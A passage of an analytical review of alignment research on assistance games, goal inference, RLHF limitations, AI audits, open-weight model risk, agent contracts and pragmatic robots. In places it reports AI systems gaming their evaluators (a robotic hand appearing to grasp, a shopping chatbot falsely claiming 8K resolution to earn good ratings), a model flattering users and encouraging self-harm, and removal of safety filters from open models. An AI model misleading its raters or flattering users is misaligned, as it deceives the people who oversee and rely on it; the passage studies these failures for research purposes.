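Suppose the drizzle cake has won five comparisons and lost none. Then α is 6, β is 1, and the mean is 6/7, or about 0.857. GOOD acts on a candidate once its mean is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02. The variance is αβ / [(α + β)²(α + β + 1)] = 6/392, or about 0.015, so the drizzle cake passes. With four wins and no losses, the mean would be 5/6, which is too low. A candidate that has lost once needs eleven wins. The variance condition has no effect at these settings, because any candidate with a mean of at least 0.85 has a variance below 0.017.

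A planning prompt then receives the candidates that passed and those that didn't. The agent searches the shop's inventory for flour and lemons, puts them in the basket, and asks about anything still unclear, perhaps the frosting. It then asks Zoe to confirm the basket and buys it. A candidate drops off the list after five losses in the current version and after seven in the first.

A candidate's score in GOOD estimates how often it beats its rivals, so a mean of 0.857 for the drizzle cake is not an 86 percent probability that Zoe wants it. In CIRL the probabilities of all the goals sum to one, so evidence for one goal counts against the others, whereas in GOOD each candidate has its own score and several can pass together. A poor candidate will therefore score well if its rivals are worse. The Baseline entry is meant to catch such cases, because the comparison prompt tells the model to choose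 it when the alternative is unlikely.

The scoring is also somewhat at odds with the idea of a changing goal. The published pseudocode doesn't reset the wins and losses between rounds, so an early comparison apparently counts as much as a late one. That suits a fixed goal that gradually becomes clear. If Zoe changes her mind, GOOD needs new proposals and comparisons to outweigh the old ones.

### What the experiments measured

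The first version of the paper tested GOOD on ten shoppers and four users of a household robot in AI2-THOR, a simulated home. The current version increases the number of household users to ten, and adds ten users who want short Python functions and five who want a fix for a real software issue. A language model played every user from a written profile. The main baseline was an agent that chose its actions based on the whole conversation without keeping a list of goals.

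Ma and colleagues also tried a simpler form of GOOD that keeps the list of candidates but prompts the model to pick the most likely one instead of using Beta scores. A language model and human raters both judged three runs with GPT-4.1-mini, and the table compares the average scores in percent.

| Task | Judge | Whole conversation, no goal list | GOOD, single best guess | GOOD, Beta scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
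| Shopping | Language model | 76.2 | 83.8 | 81.6 |
| Shopping | People | 65.1 | 76.8 | 74.8 |
| Household | Language model | 29.1 | 48.1 | 75.9 |
| Household | People | 43.8 | 61.9 | 63.5 |

Keeping a written list of goals clearly helped in the household task, where the baseline agent often talked at length, lost track of what it had learned, and then repeated useless actions. The gain in the shopping task was smaller. With o4-mini, a reasoning model, the single-guess form scored 78.3 percent, the same as the baseline, while the form with Beta scores reached 82.7 percent. GOOD was also slower, taking about 14 minutes with Beta scores in the full set of household runs with GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 4 for the baseline.

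The comparison between the last two columns matters more for the assistance game, because an agent that acts on its single best guess discards its uncertainty, the part of the method that comes from CIRL. The human raters put the two forms within two points of each other on both tasks, less than the margin of error. The language-model judge preferred the Beta scores by a wide margin in the household task. The human ratings, though, support writing the goals down much more than keeping a distribution over them.

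A 30-question test examined the inference step more closely. When the true goal was among the candidates, ranking by pairs found it every time, while direct prompting found it about 56 to 63 percent of the time. When the candidates were not guaranteed to include the true goal, every method scored between about 27 and 37 percent, a difference of about three answers, which is too small to show that one method is better than another.

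This is a good result for ranking, but it comes from the setting that CIRL assumed, in which the goal is on the list. In the open setting, the hard part is thinking of the right goal, and ranking cannot find a goal that the model never proposed.

For the current version, Ma and colleagues report that GOOD improved alignment with users' intent across its domains, including coding. But GOOD usually had more rounds of conversation than the baselines, and the whole-conversation agent usually had the fewest. Some of GOOD's advantage may therefore come from asking the user more questions. Giving every agent the same number of rounds would settle this.

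The simulated users are a bigger problem because their preference profiles never changed, and the judges scored the outcome against those fixed profiles. The users were instructed not to reveal their preferences too quickly, so the agent had to draw them out. The closest thing to a change of goal is a household user who wants a warm drink and later wants it cleaned up. The experiments therefore test whether GOOD can discover a hidden goal, but they hardly test how it handles changing goals, which the new game was designed for.

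The scoring rubrics are lenient in places where a real user would not be. In the current rubric for Zoe's basket, forbidden items account for 30 percent of the score, and including one loses only part of that. An empty basket gets 3 out of 10. Zoe is allergic to almonds and peanuts, but a basket with everything she needs plus a bag of almonds would get 8, and one that also contained peanuts would get 7.

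Another score, for interpretability, favors GOOD by design. It measures how well a reader can trace the agent's actions to its reasoning about goals, and the judge is told to count missing reasoning as a failure in itself. The baselines keep no list of goals, so they lose points regardless of how they act. A lead for GOOD on this measure is therefore not evidence that it serves users better.

Ma and colleagues checked the language-model judge against people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They report correlations of 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the household task. Each correlation appears to be calculated from only three pairs of averages, since correlating the three pairs in the table for each task gives the same figures. Three pairs of unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.85, positive or negative, about a third of the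 time.

The raters' scores are more informative than the correlations. Raters scored GOOD 10 to 12 points above the baseline in shopping and 18 to 20 points above it in the household task. This confirms that GOOD did better, but not by how much, since the language-model judge's scores gave a household gap of 47 points for the version with Beta scores. The raters were also judging records of what the agent did for a simulated user, not using GOOD for their own goals.

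### The four commitments in the new game

Two of the four commitments remain mostly intact. The agent is still uncertain about the objective, although its scores are no longer probabilities over a complete set of goals. It also still has one principal, because each conversation has a single user whose wishes determine what counts as success.

The human's role as a player is much weaker. GOOD's comparison prompt covers only which candidate better represents what the user wants, given the conversation so far, and doesn't model a person choosing her words to inform the agent. The simulated users, who were told to hold back at first, behaved in almost the opposite way to the teacher in CIRL.

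Deference is harder to judge. GOOD asks about candidates it is unsure of and seeks confirmation before it buys anything, but the planning prompt tells it to do both. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, GOOD does not estimate the value of asking. It compares a score with a threshold of 0.85, whether a mistake would mean a spare lemon or an allergic reaction. Ma and colleagues note that users can adjust the thresholds to suit their tolerance for risk, but this leaves the user, rather than the agent, to weigh the stakes.

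The experiments do not test deference in the sense of the off-switch game. No user tries to stop the agent while it has a reason to continue, and the agent never has anything to lose by asking. Responsiveness to feedback is one of five categories in a household rubric, but adjusting a breakfast order is a mild form of correction. A harder test, following the warning that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield gave in 2018, would check whether the agent still asks another question when it expects that doing so will overturn a goal it has nearly achieved.

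The work only just counts as a formal use of the assistance game. It states an extension of the game, and GOOD implements part of an approximate solution by tracking candidate goals and acting on them. Ma and colleagues do not claim that GOOD's actions maximize the shared return, so someone who required an optimal solution would classify the work as a shared problem instead of a formal use. That classification has some support, because the group published an earlier form of the method in 2024, before it introduced the open-universe game.

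Of the 31 papers the Algorithmic Alignment Group lists for 2022 to 2025, only the two on open-ended dialogue belong to this line of work.

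## Audits, robustness and contracts: the larger part of the MIT group's work

Most of the 31 papers on the Algorithmic Alignment Group's publication page have little to do with helping someone whose goal is hidden. Only *Open-Universe Assistance Games* formally uses the assistance game. Its predecessor, *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, studies the same problem but came before Ma and colleagues stated the task as a game. Five other papers also study this problem, and the remaining 24 study different ones.

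| Subject | Formal use | Shared problem | Different problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference from dialogue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Human feedback and values | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Recommender systems | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Attacks, robustness and interpretability | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Audits, policy and law | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Several agents | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All papers | 1 | 6 | 24 | 31 |

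Most of these grades are easy to assign, since a paper on copyright law or on computing equilibria doesn't depend on anyone's uncertain goals. Two of the papers on recommender systems, one about strategic users and one about changing preferences, count as shared problems because a recommender has to infer what people want from their choices. The least certain grade is for a study of how researchers test language models for cultural values. The study concerns whether a model's values match people's, but a strict grader could move it to the last column.

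The page is also incomplete. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a paper on RLHF that Hadfield-Menell wrote with Anand Siththaranjan and Cassidy Laidlaw, and *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) cites a 2022 paper on how artificial agents learn to follow and enforce norms. The page lists neither paper. The first would count as a shared problem and the second as a different one, so adding them would hardly change the proportions.

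The page lists nothing from 2026. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), published in February of that year, is the second edition of a database that began in the group. It also addresses a different problem, and Hadfield-Menell is not one of its authors.

The largest row covers attacks on models, including tampering, along with defenses and the study of models' inner workings.

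### The limits of human feedback

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys the flaws of RLHF, which was already the standard way to finish training a language model. Stephen Casper was a student in Hadfield-Menell's group. The paper's 32 authors also include Dragan and three other people who once held posts at CHAI: Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Erdem Biyik and Dorsa Sadigh.

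The survey goes through RLHF step by step and separates problems that improvements to RLHF could solve from "fundamental" ones, which would need a different method. In one example of a solvable problem, people trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object but could see the scene only as a flat picture. The hand learned to move between them and the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it.

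One fundamental problem is that people cannot judge difficult work well, even with plenty of time. In one study the survey cites, evaluators with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. Another is that a system can score well by misleading its evaluators. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers should either avoid RLHF where these problems matter or compensate with other safety measures. They also propose that companies disclose how they carry out RLHF so that outsiders can audit it. The survey describes practice in 2023, and they expected some of its technical claims to become outdated.

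Its formal account of RLHF starts from one human whose wishes fit a single reward function, which is also how the assistance game starts. Slocum and colleagues instead consider a population that disagrees. Suppose a share p of raters prefer answer y to the only alternative. They prove that the best policy under RLHF gives y a probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · p^(1/β)

Here π₀ is the model before this stage of training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. If 80 percent of raters prefer y, the original model gives both answers equal probability, and β is 0.1, the raters' ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. The trained model gives the majority's answer 99.9999 percent of the time. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the ratio to a power between 10 and 100.

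Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to a penalty that does two jobs at once. It favors answers the original model would have found likely, and it favors variety. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives variety a separate weight α:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF, and setting α to 1 restores the 80/20 split. But quality falls when α is high, and the method worked best at values in between. With β at 0.1, the majority still gets 99.9 percent of the answers when α is 0.2, and 94 percent when α is 0.5. A developer who wants fair representation therefore has to raise α far above β.

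The main experiments used versions of Mistral 7B, a small language model. The baseline was direct preference optimization, a simpler alternative to RLHF that has no separate reward model. Developers commonly make such a model's answers more varied by raising its "temperature", which makes the odds of the possible next words more even. Soft Preference Learning beat this method on all nine combinations of a quality measure with a diversity measure. On hard grade-school math problems, with 128 attempts each, it beat the baseline by 10 percent and the temperature method by 4 percent. The baseline did best on easy and medium problems.

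The math result is weak evidence about minority opinions. A version with α only 1.2 times β did relatively well on every set of problems, but in the 80/20 example that setting would give the minority's answer about once in 100,000 attempts. It is also unclear how much disagreement a developer should preserve. Raters disagreed 37 percent of the time in one of the datasets. Slocum and colleagues note that much of this disagreement is probably error, which a bias toward the majority helps to remove.

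### How reliable are tests of cultural values?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined the most common way to check whether a model reflects many people's values, which is to give it a survey written for people. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five are now old, so the results are better evidence about the tests than about current systems.

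The first experiment used 180 questions with human answers from 15 countries. Khan and colleagues changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. The changes in format often shifted the models' answers by more than that, so reversing the order of the options could make a model's answers seem to match a different country.

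A second experiment tested for preferences that a model might show without stating them. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to produce 600 pairs across six dimensions of culture. The models then rated the letters. Asking a model to explain itself before giving a rating had an effect of 0.770 on long-term versus short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on attitudes to unequal power. Another change was to ask the model to answer as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. This is less trivial than Khan and colleagues suggest, because those people might reasonably look for different things in a letter.

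They next asked the models to answer as people from particular countries would. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. An automatically optimized prompt cut this to 1.94, a large improvement, but another country's answers were still a better guide than the model's. Part of the gap may arise because a country's figures combine many people's answers, so extremes cancel out. An individual citizen might also be far from the national average. Comparing the models with individual respondents would show how much this matters.

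The last experiment re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking when they forced the model to choose, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison between the 11 countries. Their scoring differed from the original study's, so this is not an exact replication. The neutral answers don't prove that the model is impartial, since it may have learned that neutrality is the acceptable reply. But the ranking did depend on the absence of a neutral option.

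Khan and colleagues conclude that a model's answers are largely constructed in response to how someone asks. If they are right, a single survey is a poor basis for certifying whose values a language model has. Ma and colleagues made a similar assumption about people when they let the human's goal change during a conversation.

### Oversight from outside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access that a company can give an auditor. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal signals, and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access falls between the two. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data and the company's own test results.

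They argue against relying on queries because there are far too many possible inputs to test. Queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. A company that knows the test cases can also correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor with full access can search more efficiently, study the model separately from its filters, and check whether further training brings back an ability that the developer tried to remove. Documents can also point to problems, for instance by showing that the people who rated the training data were unrepresentative, which tells the auditor which biases to look for.

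Developers object that such audits could leak valuable models. Casper and colleagues propose three precautions: remote tools that let auditors study the weights without copying them, secure rooms at the company, and legal duties like those of financial auditors. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. They admit that nobody has yet worked out how to make remote tools both flexible and secure.

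*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum, because queries produce concrete evidence of how a system behaves in practice, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk than stronger access. This is compatible with the claim that queries are not enough. The remaining dispute is over when the benefits of stronger access outweigh its drawbacks, and neither argument includes measurements of this. Researchers could give several teams the same flawed model with different levels of access and count the flaws each team finds.

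Outsiders often don't even have the documents. For *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) built a public database of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. They found that developers said plenty about what their agents could do and little about safety. The second edition, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 agents in more depth, with 45 pieces of information for each. No public information was available for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56 percent), compared with about 8 percent of all other entries. Only four agents had safety documentation of their own, rather than just for the underlying model, though a case study in the same work counts only two.

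The researchers relied on published information and did not test the agents, so an empty entry doesn't prove that a company did no safety work. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries and could easily have reported good results, but only 23 percent replied, and only four provided substantive comments.

Part of the index bears on corrigibility. It lists a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four that act autonomously. The off-switch game shows why a robot might not disable its off switch, but this result is of little use if a product has no switch or its user cannot interrupt a task under way.

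Models with openly available weights make this even harder. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that anyone who downloads such a model can modify it, remove the filters around it and pass it on. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after people found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with over 3 million downloads a month.

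The paper sets out 16 open problems in five areas: choosing training data, making models resist tampering, testing them under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracking them after release. It reports conflicting results on filtering training data. Several studies found that leaving out dangerous material reduced what a model knew about biological risks, and one team did this with less than 1 percent of the compute used for training. Another team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Companies often don't report how much data they removed, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

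### Contracts between agents

The third main line of work concerns systems that each pursue their own goal. Christoffersen and colleagues asked how selfish agents could be brought to cooperate. They borrowed an idea from economics and let the agents sign contracts that transfer reward from one to another.

Their simplest example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. The table gives one player's payoff with and without a contract under which a player who defects pays the other 1.5.

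| Player's choice | No contract, other cooperates | No contract, other defects | Contract, other cooperates | Contract, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Defect | 0 | −2 | −1.5 | −2 |

Without the contract, each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get −2. The contract makes cooperating better by 0.5, whatever the other does, so both cooperate and get −1. If both defect, their payments cancel. Any payment above 1 would work, because a player gains 1 by defecting. Both are better off under the contract, so both have a reason to sign it.

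In the general version, one agent proposes a contract and every other agent can veto it. If all accept, its transfers become part of their rewards, and no agent can break the contract. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can observe everything and the available contracts are varied enough, selfish agents will reach the highest possible total reward in every equilibrium that doesn't rest on empty threats.

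The proof also shows that the proposer can take the whole gain from a contract. The other agents will reject anything that leaves them worse off than having no contract, so the most the proposer can get is the highest possible total minus what the others would get by refusing. In the example, the best total is −2 and the other player gets −2 without a contract, so the proposer can get 0 by charging the other player a signing fee of 1. Letting more than one agent propose contracts doesn't solve this, because the best total may then no longer be guaranteed.

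The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents in five environments. In one of them, Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, but cleaning earns no reward. Under a contract, the other agents can pay the one who cleans. The researchers first trained the agents on random contracts so that they could learn what each was worth, then trained them to propose and accept contracts. In the three more complex environments, this method at least matched a single controller that chose every agent's actions, except in a two-agent setting where food was so plentiful that there was hardly any conflict to resolve. That standard is lower than it sounds because a single controller has trouble learning to choose actions for many agents at once.

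The researchers designed each family of contracts by hand. In Cleanup the agents chose only how much to pay for each piece of waste removed, so a person had already worked out that cleaning should be rewarded. The theorem requires contracts that can depend on every state and action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had argued in 2018 that nobody can write such a contract in practice.

In the work on contracts between AI systems, each agent knows its own reward, and no agent has to infer what a human wants. The problem is therefore different from assistance, though both draw on the economics of incentives.

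### One agenda or several

The group's research could still be a single project. An assistance game has a system and one person, and Hadfield-Menell may have moved on to systems accountable to a whole society. The Algorithmic Alignment Group describes its subject as how people and AI systems interact in "value learning, incentives, recommendation, debugging, and policy". His Boston University biography mentions the goals of users "and of society at large", and the design of structures needed to oversee AI. In economics, a principal who cannot see what her agent does will pay for monitoring, such as an audit.

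Some of the papers support this account. The RLHF survey describes the flaws of human feedback, then presents audits as a partial remedy. In 2022 Hadfield-Menell and R. J. Yew proposed a "penalty default" for AI harms. In contract law, this is a rule that disadvantages the better-informed side unless it discloses what it knows. All four of Casper's papers on the group's list for that year are about attacks or interpretability, so the group was interested in disclosure before he turned to policy.

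However, "oversight for society" is broad enough to describe almost any work on AI safety. None of the audit papers discussed here models society as a principal whose wishes a system must infer, so the link to the assistance game is an analogy that nobody in the group has developed into a theory.

The names on the papers suggest a simpler explanation for much of the list, that students brought their own interests. Casper co-wrote 20 of the 31 papers and was first author of 13. He co-wrote all 12 on attacks, robustness and interpretability, and 6 of the 8 on audits, policy and law, but none on dialogue, recommender systems or several agents. Andreas Haupt co-wrote all three papers on several agents and two of the three on recommender systems. The statement of contributions in the audit paper by Casper and colleagues lists Casper and Carson Ezell as its central writers and organizers, and Hadfield-Menell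 as one of five people who gave high-level feedback and guidance. In a talk published by FAR.AI, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper describes the open-weight paper as an attempt to lay out an agenda and "incubate the field".

Authorship is imperfect evidence of who chose the research questions. As head of the laboratory, Hadfield-Menell decides whom to recruit and what to fund, and he is an author of at least 29 of the 31 papers. Still, Casper's influence as a student better explains the amount of work on attacks, which he was publishing from the first year on the list. The work on disclosure, diverse preferences and contracts fits better with the idea that the group was extending its research from one user to society. The group's papers without Casper will be better evidence of how much of the agenda was his.

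## People who signal and robots that interpret: Fisac's laboratory at Princeton

Jaime Fernández Fisac's group at Princeton has worked directly on the idea that a person may choose her actions partly to inform the system, which GOOD, the MIT group's method, makes little use of. A pedagogic action is one that the human chooses partly because it will reveal her goal. A robot interprets her action pragmatically if it treats the action as a deliberate signal, and so considers what she would have done if she had wanted something else. People often do this in conversation. If a guest says that some of the biscuits were good, the host concludes that others weren't. Researchers call a robot literal if it skips this step and assumes that the human acts as though she were alone.

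Fisac directs the Safe Robotics Laboratory. His home page, *Jaime Fernández Fisac*, lists three research areas: robots that learn without causing accidents, robots that stay safe among people and other machines, and AI systems that prevent harm in open-ended settings such as dialogue. In 2023 he also co-founded Vault Robotics, a startup that develops delivery robots. Judging by their titles, none of the papers the lab announced between September 2023 and April 2026 is about assistance games, but the group does have a 2026 paper on the subject, which returns to a question Fisac worked on as a student.

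### Soup or salad

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, which Fisac and his colleagues wrote at Berkeley, brought both ideas into the CIRL game. They adapted a model of human teaching that one of them, Thomas Griffiths, had helped to develop. In their version, the human picks an action with probability

πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp( β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) )

Q is the total reward the pair can expect after these two actions, given the robot's belief b. A higher β means she chooses the better action more reliably, whereas in the off-switch game it meant the reverse. The formula is circular, because Q depends on how the robot will interpret her action, and the right interpretation depends on how she chooses. Fisac and his colleagues therefore solved for two mutually consistent rules, one for how she chooses and one for how the robot interprets her choice.

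In one example, a human wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. Only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn, she waits. A literal robot learns too little from this to infer the right recipe. A pragmatic robot, seeing the same actions, reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to confirm its guess, so it takes the pause as evidence that she wants soup.

They also calculated how often each approach would produce the right meal when there were four recipes and the robot began with no favorite.

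| How reliably the human chooses | Literal approach | Pragmatic-pedagogic approach |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

These figures come from simulated people, and the robot in the last column had an exact model of them. The paper also left two problems open. First, several codes can work equally well. If a human has a red and a blue button, red could mean "fetch the red object" or "fetch the blue one", and either works if both players use the same code. Second, the robot has to plan over every belief it might come to hold, which still takes too much computation for large problems.

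### Two shapes and one decision

In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac addressed both difficulties for a restricted class of games. They replaced the circular reasoning with a chain of four steps.

| Level | Player | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Human | Pursues her goal as if she were working alone |
| R1 | Robot | Assumes the human is H0, updates its belief and responds |
| H2 | Human | Predicts R1's response and chooses the action that gives the best joint result |
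| R3 | Robot | Assumes the human is H2, updates its belief and responds |

R3 is the robot that acts, and it uses the other three as models to work out what the human's action means. The chain starts with R1, which learns by the standard method of inverse reinforcement learning, and adds one round of reasoning on each side.

Their example is a building task with four blocks. Two are already stacked, the human places the third, and the robot places the fourth. The human wants one of two shapes, wide or tall. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns the pair 1 point, and each wrong block loses them 1.

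Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a prior probability b, and the human places her block at the side. Working alone, someone who wanted the wide shape would always do this. Someone who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time, since she could equally well start with the top. By Bayes' rule, R1's new probability for the wide shape is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

R1 will place its block at the side only if this probability exceeds 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3. If b is 0.2, the probability rises to 0.4/1.2, or 1/3, and the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. Had she placed her block on top instead, the robot would have inferred with certainty that she wanted the tall shape and finished it from the side, so she gets the tall shape whichever move she makes. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already describes a human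 who never makes a mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling and describe the literal robot as incorrigible in the short term.

H2 breaks the tie between the two moves by considering what R1 might do next. She assumes R1 usually makes the move it rates higher but sometimes makes the other. With b at 0.2 and R1's reliability parameter set to 1, R1 would follow a side block with another side block 34 percent of the time, and a top block with another top block 12 percent of the time. This gives her the following expected scores.

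| Her goal | Places her block at the side | Places her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the wide shape should place her block at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape should now place hers on top, although either move would have suited her if she were working alone. A side block therefore signals the wide shape. R3 expects this, so if the human always makes the better move, seeing a side block raises its belief in the wide shape from 0.2 to 1. R3 then places its own block at the side, and the pair scores 2. The chain also determines which move signals which shape, because it starts with what a person working alone would do.

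R3's belief reaches 100 percent only in the limit of perfect rationality. With the scores above, it is 71 percent if the human's β is 5 and 95 percent if β is 10. It passes 50 percent at a β of about 2.7, so R3 will build the right shape even when its partner is fairly unreliable, though without much confidence.

The signal also depends on the human imagining that R1 sometimes slips. If R1 never slipped, it would build the tall shape after either move, so each human would be indifferent between her two moves and R3 would learn nothing from the comparison. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that as R1 becomes more reliable, H2's rationality has to grow exponentially to compensate. If R1's parameter were 10 instead of 1, the human would need a β of about 1,700 to bring R3's belief to 95 percent. The designer can avoid this by choosing a low value for R1's parameter. But R1 is meant to be the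 robot the human has in mind, and nobody has checked whether people imagine their helpers making mistakes at that rate.

### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies when the game is action-separable, though it does not solve every assistance game. Action-separability requires two things. First, no action can be best for H2 under two different goals, so each action she chooses identifies a single goal. Second, after any of these actions, the pair must still be able to score as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start, so signaling does not lower the best score they can reach.

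The proof is short. The first condition lets the robot identify the goal from one action, and the second ensures that this action doesn't lower the pair's score. From then on, the pair can play as though there had never been any uncertainty. No pair of strategies can score higher, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Their algorithm tests both conditions and returns the code linking actions to goals. The computation grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions open to each player, so the robot can do it while the human waits.

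Both conditions are hard to meet. The paperclip example from the original CIRL paper fails the second. A human with θ at 0.49 gives up 0.02 on her own move to tell the robot that she values the two items almost equally. If the robot already knew θ, she could make two staples and still receive 50 of each from it. The first condition means that a game can't have more possible goals than the human has actions, since every goal needs at least one action of its own. The block example just meets this requirement, with two goals and two moves. A shopper's goals, expressed in ordinary language, would far outnumber her possible replies to any one question unless the system let her answer in her own words. The robot would then have to know how she would phrase each goal.

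Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the games in which an action only narrows down the goals. They test only the block task, with different priors and levels of rationality and no human participants. They also exclude other moves, such as placing a block far away, because they consider these very unlikely under either goal. In practice, someone who saw the wrong shape going up could knock the block away or say "stop". The literal robot is therefore incorrigible in the sense that neither of the two moves available to the human changes the result. R3 is corrigible in the sense that the human can get either shape. Neither robot has an off switch that it could protect or disable.

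Even with these restrictions, the work is a clear formal use of the assistance game.

### People who do not signal

Milli and Dragan, both at Berkeley, raised the main objection to pragmatic robots in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019). They asked whether it is worse to take a deliberate signal literally or to see a signal where there was none. They proved that, in any game where both players share a reward, the second mistake can never leave the pair better off than the first.

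Three comparisons rank the four combinations of human and robot. When the human signals, a pragmatic robot does at least as well as a literal one, because it is the best response to her. When the robot is literal, a human who signals does at least as well as one who doesn't, because she has improved her behavior for that robot. When the human doesn't signal, a literal robot does at least as well as a pragmatic one, because it is the best response to that human. The worst combination is therefore a pragmatic robot and a human who doesn't signal.

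In the block task, this gives the following average scores out of 2 if b is 0.2, the players make no mistakes, and one person in five actually wants the wide shape.

| Human | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Does not signal | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is what four people in five want. The pragmatic robot builds the right shape for everyone who signals. But a person who wants the tall shape and isn't thinking about signals will put her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then confidently build the wrong shape. At this prior, the pragmatic robot does better on average only if more than half of the people it works with are signaling. If the prior for the wide shape were 0.01, 98 percent of them would have to be signaling.

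Milli and Dragan also tested the two robots on real behavior, using demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier study. Each participant walked through a grid with tiles of three colors, and each color was either safe or took away 2 points. Some participants earned points only for their own route. The experimenters told the others that a learner would watch their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. The robots then had to infer which colors were safe.

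As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the pragmatic one even when people were trying to teach. One reason is that people differ. The model of a teacher was a better fit than the model of someone acting alone for only 70 percent of those trying to teach. But when Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell only to 90 percent. That drop is too small to explain the result, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

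The pragmatic robot did no better with a more accurate model of people, a mixture that predicted the demonstrations much more closely. Milli and Dragan show why this can happen with an invented dataset, in which one model makes the observed behavior four times as likely as another does but is worse at recovering the goals behind it. A model can predict behavior well by getting common actions right, but inferring a goal depends on the actions that distinguish it from other goals. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots that people find easy to teach, which might mean simpler ones.

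Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, whether or not its model of her is accurate, so she has more control over the outcome. The block task supports this, since she can't get the wide shape at all with the literal robot but can get either shape with the pragmatic one, once she knows that a side block means wide and a top block means tall. The literal robot does better on average with people who don't signal because it ignores the minority who want the wide shape.

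This changes the standard from how well the robot does with people as they are to what a person could make it do. The second standard matters more for corrigibility, and it suits a robot that someone will use for years. But control is of little use to someone who doesn't know the code. The reply fits rather well with Milli and Dragan's suggestion about teachable robots, because a simple code might be easy to learn. An experiment could settle much of this by giving people one of the two robots for twenty rounds, without explaining the code, and recording how often they got the shape they wanted in the last few rounds.

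### Feedback after the purchase

The group's work on language models starts from another failure of human judgment. In RLHF, a rater usually judges an answer before it has had any consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that the rating is therefore a prediction, which the model can influence. A shopping assistant that falsely claims a television has 8K resolution will get a good rating from a customer who wants 8K if the customer rates it before the television arrives.

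Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the rater a likely outcome before they judge the conversation. The chatbot gives its advice, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and a second language model, the "world model", works out whether the product meets her needs. The simulated outcome may be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by raising false hopes. It could still learn to exploit a steady bias in the world model, such as a tendency to overrate one brand.

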